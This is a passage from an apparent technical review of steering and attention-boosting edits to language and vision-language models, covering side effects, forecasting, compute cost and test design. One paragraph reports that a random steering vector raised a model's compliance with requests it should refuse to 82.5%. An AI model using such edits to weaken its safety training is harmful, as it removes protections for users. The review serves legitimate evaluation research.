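Strong edits can also damage the text itself. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make a text-only model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, follow an instruction. They tested 15 tasks, such as writing in a sad tone, and used a language model to score each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and relevance to the user's question.

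Two of the methods raise attention to the instruction in every head. InstABoost adds the same number to the attention logits of all instruction tokens, like the uniform boost to image tokens described earlier. SpotLight sets a minimum share of attention for the instruction and boosts heads more the further they fall below it. The other main group of methods adds steering vectors to hidden states. One of these, DiffMean, uses a difference of averages, as AmbiSteer does.

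As each method's strength increased on two tasks, DiffMean's fluency collapsed, SpotLight's replies lost relevance, and InstABoost's replies mostly stayed fluent and relevant. The table shows how replies to "How do you define art?" changed when the instruction was to sound sad.

| Method | Strength | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| DiffMean | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight | At least 20% of attention | 1 | 2 |
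| SpotLight | At least 40% of attention | 1 | 0 |
| InstABoost | Weights multiplied by 3 | 2 | 2 |
| InstABoost | Weights multiplied by 19 | 1 | 2 |

At the higher strength, DiffMean produced a chain of repeated phrases about loss and grief. SpotLight produced readable sentences about feeling sad but didn't define art. InstABoost also lost a point for fluency, but its reply answered the question.

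The two attention methods differ most in heads that normally ignore the instruction. If a head gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention, InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 raises this to about 2%, so the head can still function as usual. With a target of 40%, SpotLight multiplies the weight by 400, which gives the instruction about 29% after the softmax. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that such a forced shift displaces information from the question. Guaranteeing the image a fixed share of attention in every head could cause the same problem, because some heads may be needed to carry the words of the question.

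InstABoost wasn't the best method on every task. SpotLight followed instructions about emotion more often (93% against 88%), and the plain instruction did slightly better at avoiding toxic text (64% against 62%, a difference well within the margin of error).

The most worrying result is that adding a vector in a random direction raised the model's compliance with requests it should refuse from almost zero to 82.5%. A steering vector can therefore weaken a model's safety training even if the vector's direction has nothing to do with safety.

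*HACK* (2025) also found large side effects in text-only models. Steering the residual stream markedly lowered factual accuracy, while adding vectors to the outputs of attention heads lowered it least. Bu and colleagues found that their attention edit for vision-language models reduced fluency and the variety of word pairs when it ran at every word, and that a gate limited the damage.

### Can anyone predict the side effects?

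Steering can affect more than fluency and relevance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affects 66 others, from brevity to refusing harmful requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with text prompts only, although the Gemma models can also process images.

For each behaviour, the researchers built a steering vector and applied it at five strengths, within a range that didn't make the text degenerate. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each score against steering strength gave the size and direction of the side effect.

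Steering for one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median change over the full range of steering strengths was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These random directions seem harmless compared with the ones that broke refusals in Llama-3, but Guardieiro and colleagues had tuned the strength of the Llama-3 directions to produce the largest effect.

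Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, whatever behaviour it targeted, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects. A vector meant to improve a model's grounding may also shorten its captions, which is a further reason to record caption length when testing a vector.

Side effects also depended on which behaviour the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects like these. Similarly, a vector that encourages a vision-language model to acknowledge ambiguity could make it describe each reading less carefully.

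Measuring every pair took about 128,000 replies per model, so Ong and colleagues tried to forecast the effects from fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies. They trained a linear map W that predicts how a change in one layer appears four to five layers later, and a linear probe rⱼ that recognises behaviour j in the later layer. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, the forecast is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W·vᵢ) · rⱼ

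For example, suppose the map turns a steering vector into (0.5, −1) and the probe for thoroughness is (1, 2). The forecast is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so steering should make the model less thorough.

Among the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast direction was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts were worse at predicting size. Developers who already had measurements from other steering vectors could find the largest effects more accurately by looking for behaviours that steering usually disturbs than by using the forecasts.

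The forecast gets the direction wrong in about a quarter of the flagged cases, so it can help decide what to test first but can't replace the tests. The scores are also uncertain. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of 15 important behaviours. It is unknown whether the same method would predict changes in how a model uses images.

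### Time and memory

Contrastive decoding requires a second run of the model for every word, although SID reduces the computation by dropping most image tokens. A steering vector or a fixed attention boost needs only an addition or multiplication at the chosen layers. Prefill-Time Intervention's single edit slowed generation much less than steering throughout the reply. Kim and colleagues' edit also adds little computation, because the vision encoder runs only once per image.

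A gate adds overhead, and the amount depends on what it reads. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that a detector that looks for signs of hallucination in the hidden states of text-only models added 0.3 milliseconds per token and 18.4 MB of temporary memory. The added time for a 200-token reply is 0.06 seconds. A gate that relies on a second model, as AmbiSteer's sometimes does, adds much more overhead.

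Methods that read attention weights can need far more memory than the gate. Efficient attention software doesn't store the full table of weights between positions. To use SID with Qwen2.5-VL, Bendre and colleagues had to switch the model to an implementation that computes this table. For LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, the table has 640 × 640 entries in each of 32 heads, or about 26 MB per layer at two bytes per entry. An input ten times as long would need 2.6 GB per layer while the model processes the prompt. Adding a constant to chosen logits doesn't require reading the table, so it can avoid most of this memory use.

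Preparation also takes time. Of the 16 methods for editing internal states that Huang examined most closely, six needed sample data to set a threshold, a direction or a strength. A vector that takes almost no time to apply can therefore take a long time to find, and Huang recommends reporting the two times separately.

### What a test should measure

A change in average accuracy can hide many new errors. Huang suggests separating the answers that an edit corrects from those it spoils:

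repair rate = answers changed from wrong to right / answers that were wrong before

harm rate = answers changed from right to wrong / answers that were right before

Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. One edit corrects 20 answers and spoils 6, and another corrects 60 and spoils 46. Both raise accuracy from 85.0% to 86.4%, but their harm rates are 0.7% and 5.4%. Someone who relies on the model's existing answers would probably prefer the first edit.

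The following set of measurements would reveal the side effects described here.

| What to test | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Accuracy, yes-rate, repair rate and harm rate | Greedy decoding, and one constant added to every margin |
| Captions | CHAIRi, CHAIRs, recall and length | Unedited captions of the same length |
| Open answers | Fluency, repetition, relevance and factual errors | A prompt that asks for the same behaviour |
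| General ability | Accuracy on visual questions and on questions that need stored knowledge | The unedited model |
| Ambiguous and clear inputs, in several wordings | How often the model acknowledges ambiguity, and whether the readings it names are correct | The unedited model, and questions about readings the image doesn't support |
| Running the edit | Time per word, peak memory and preparation | Greedy decoding on the same hardware |

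Each row covers a failure that the others might not detect. Removing attention heads can make knowledge-based answers worse while visual answers stay correct. A fluent list of possible answers can contain false descriptions, as some of AmbiSteer's lists did.

Developers should take these measurements at several strengths and include a random edit of the same size to show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. They should choose the final strength, and the constant they compare it with, using questions outside the final test.
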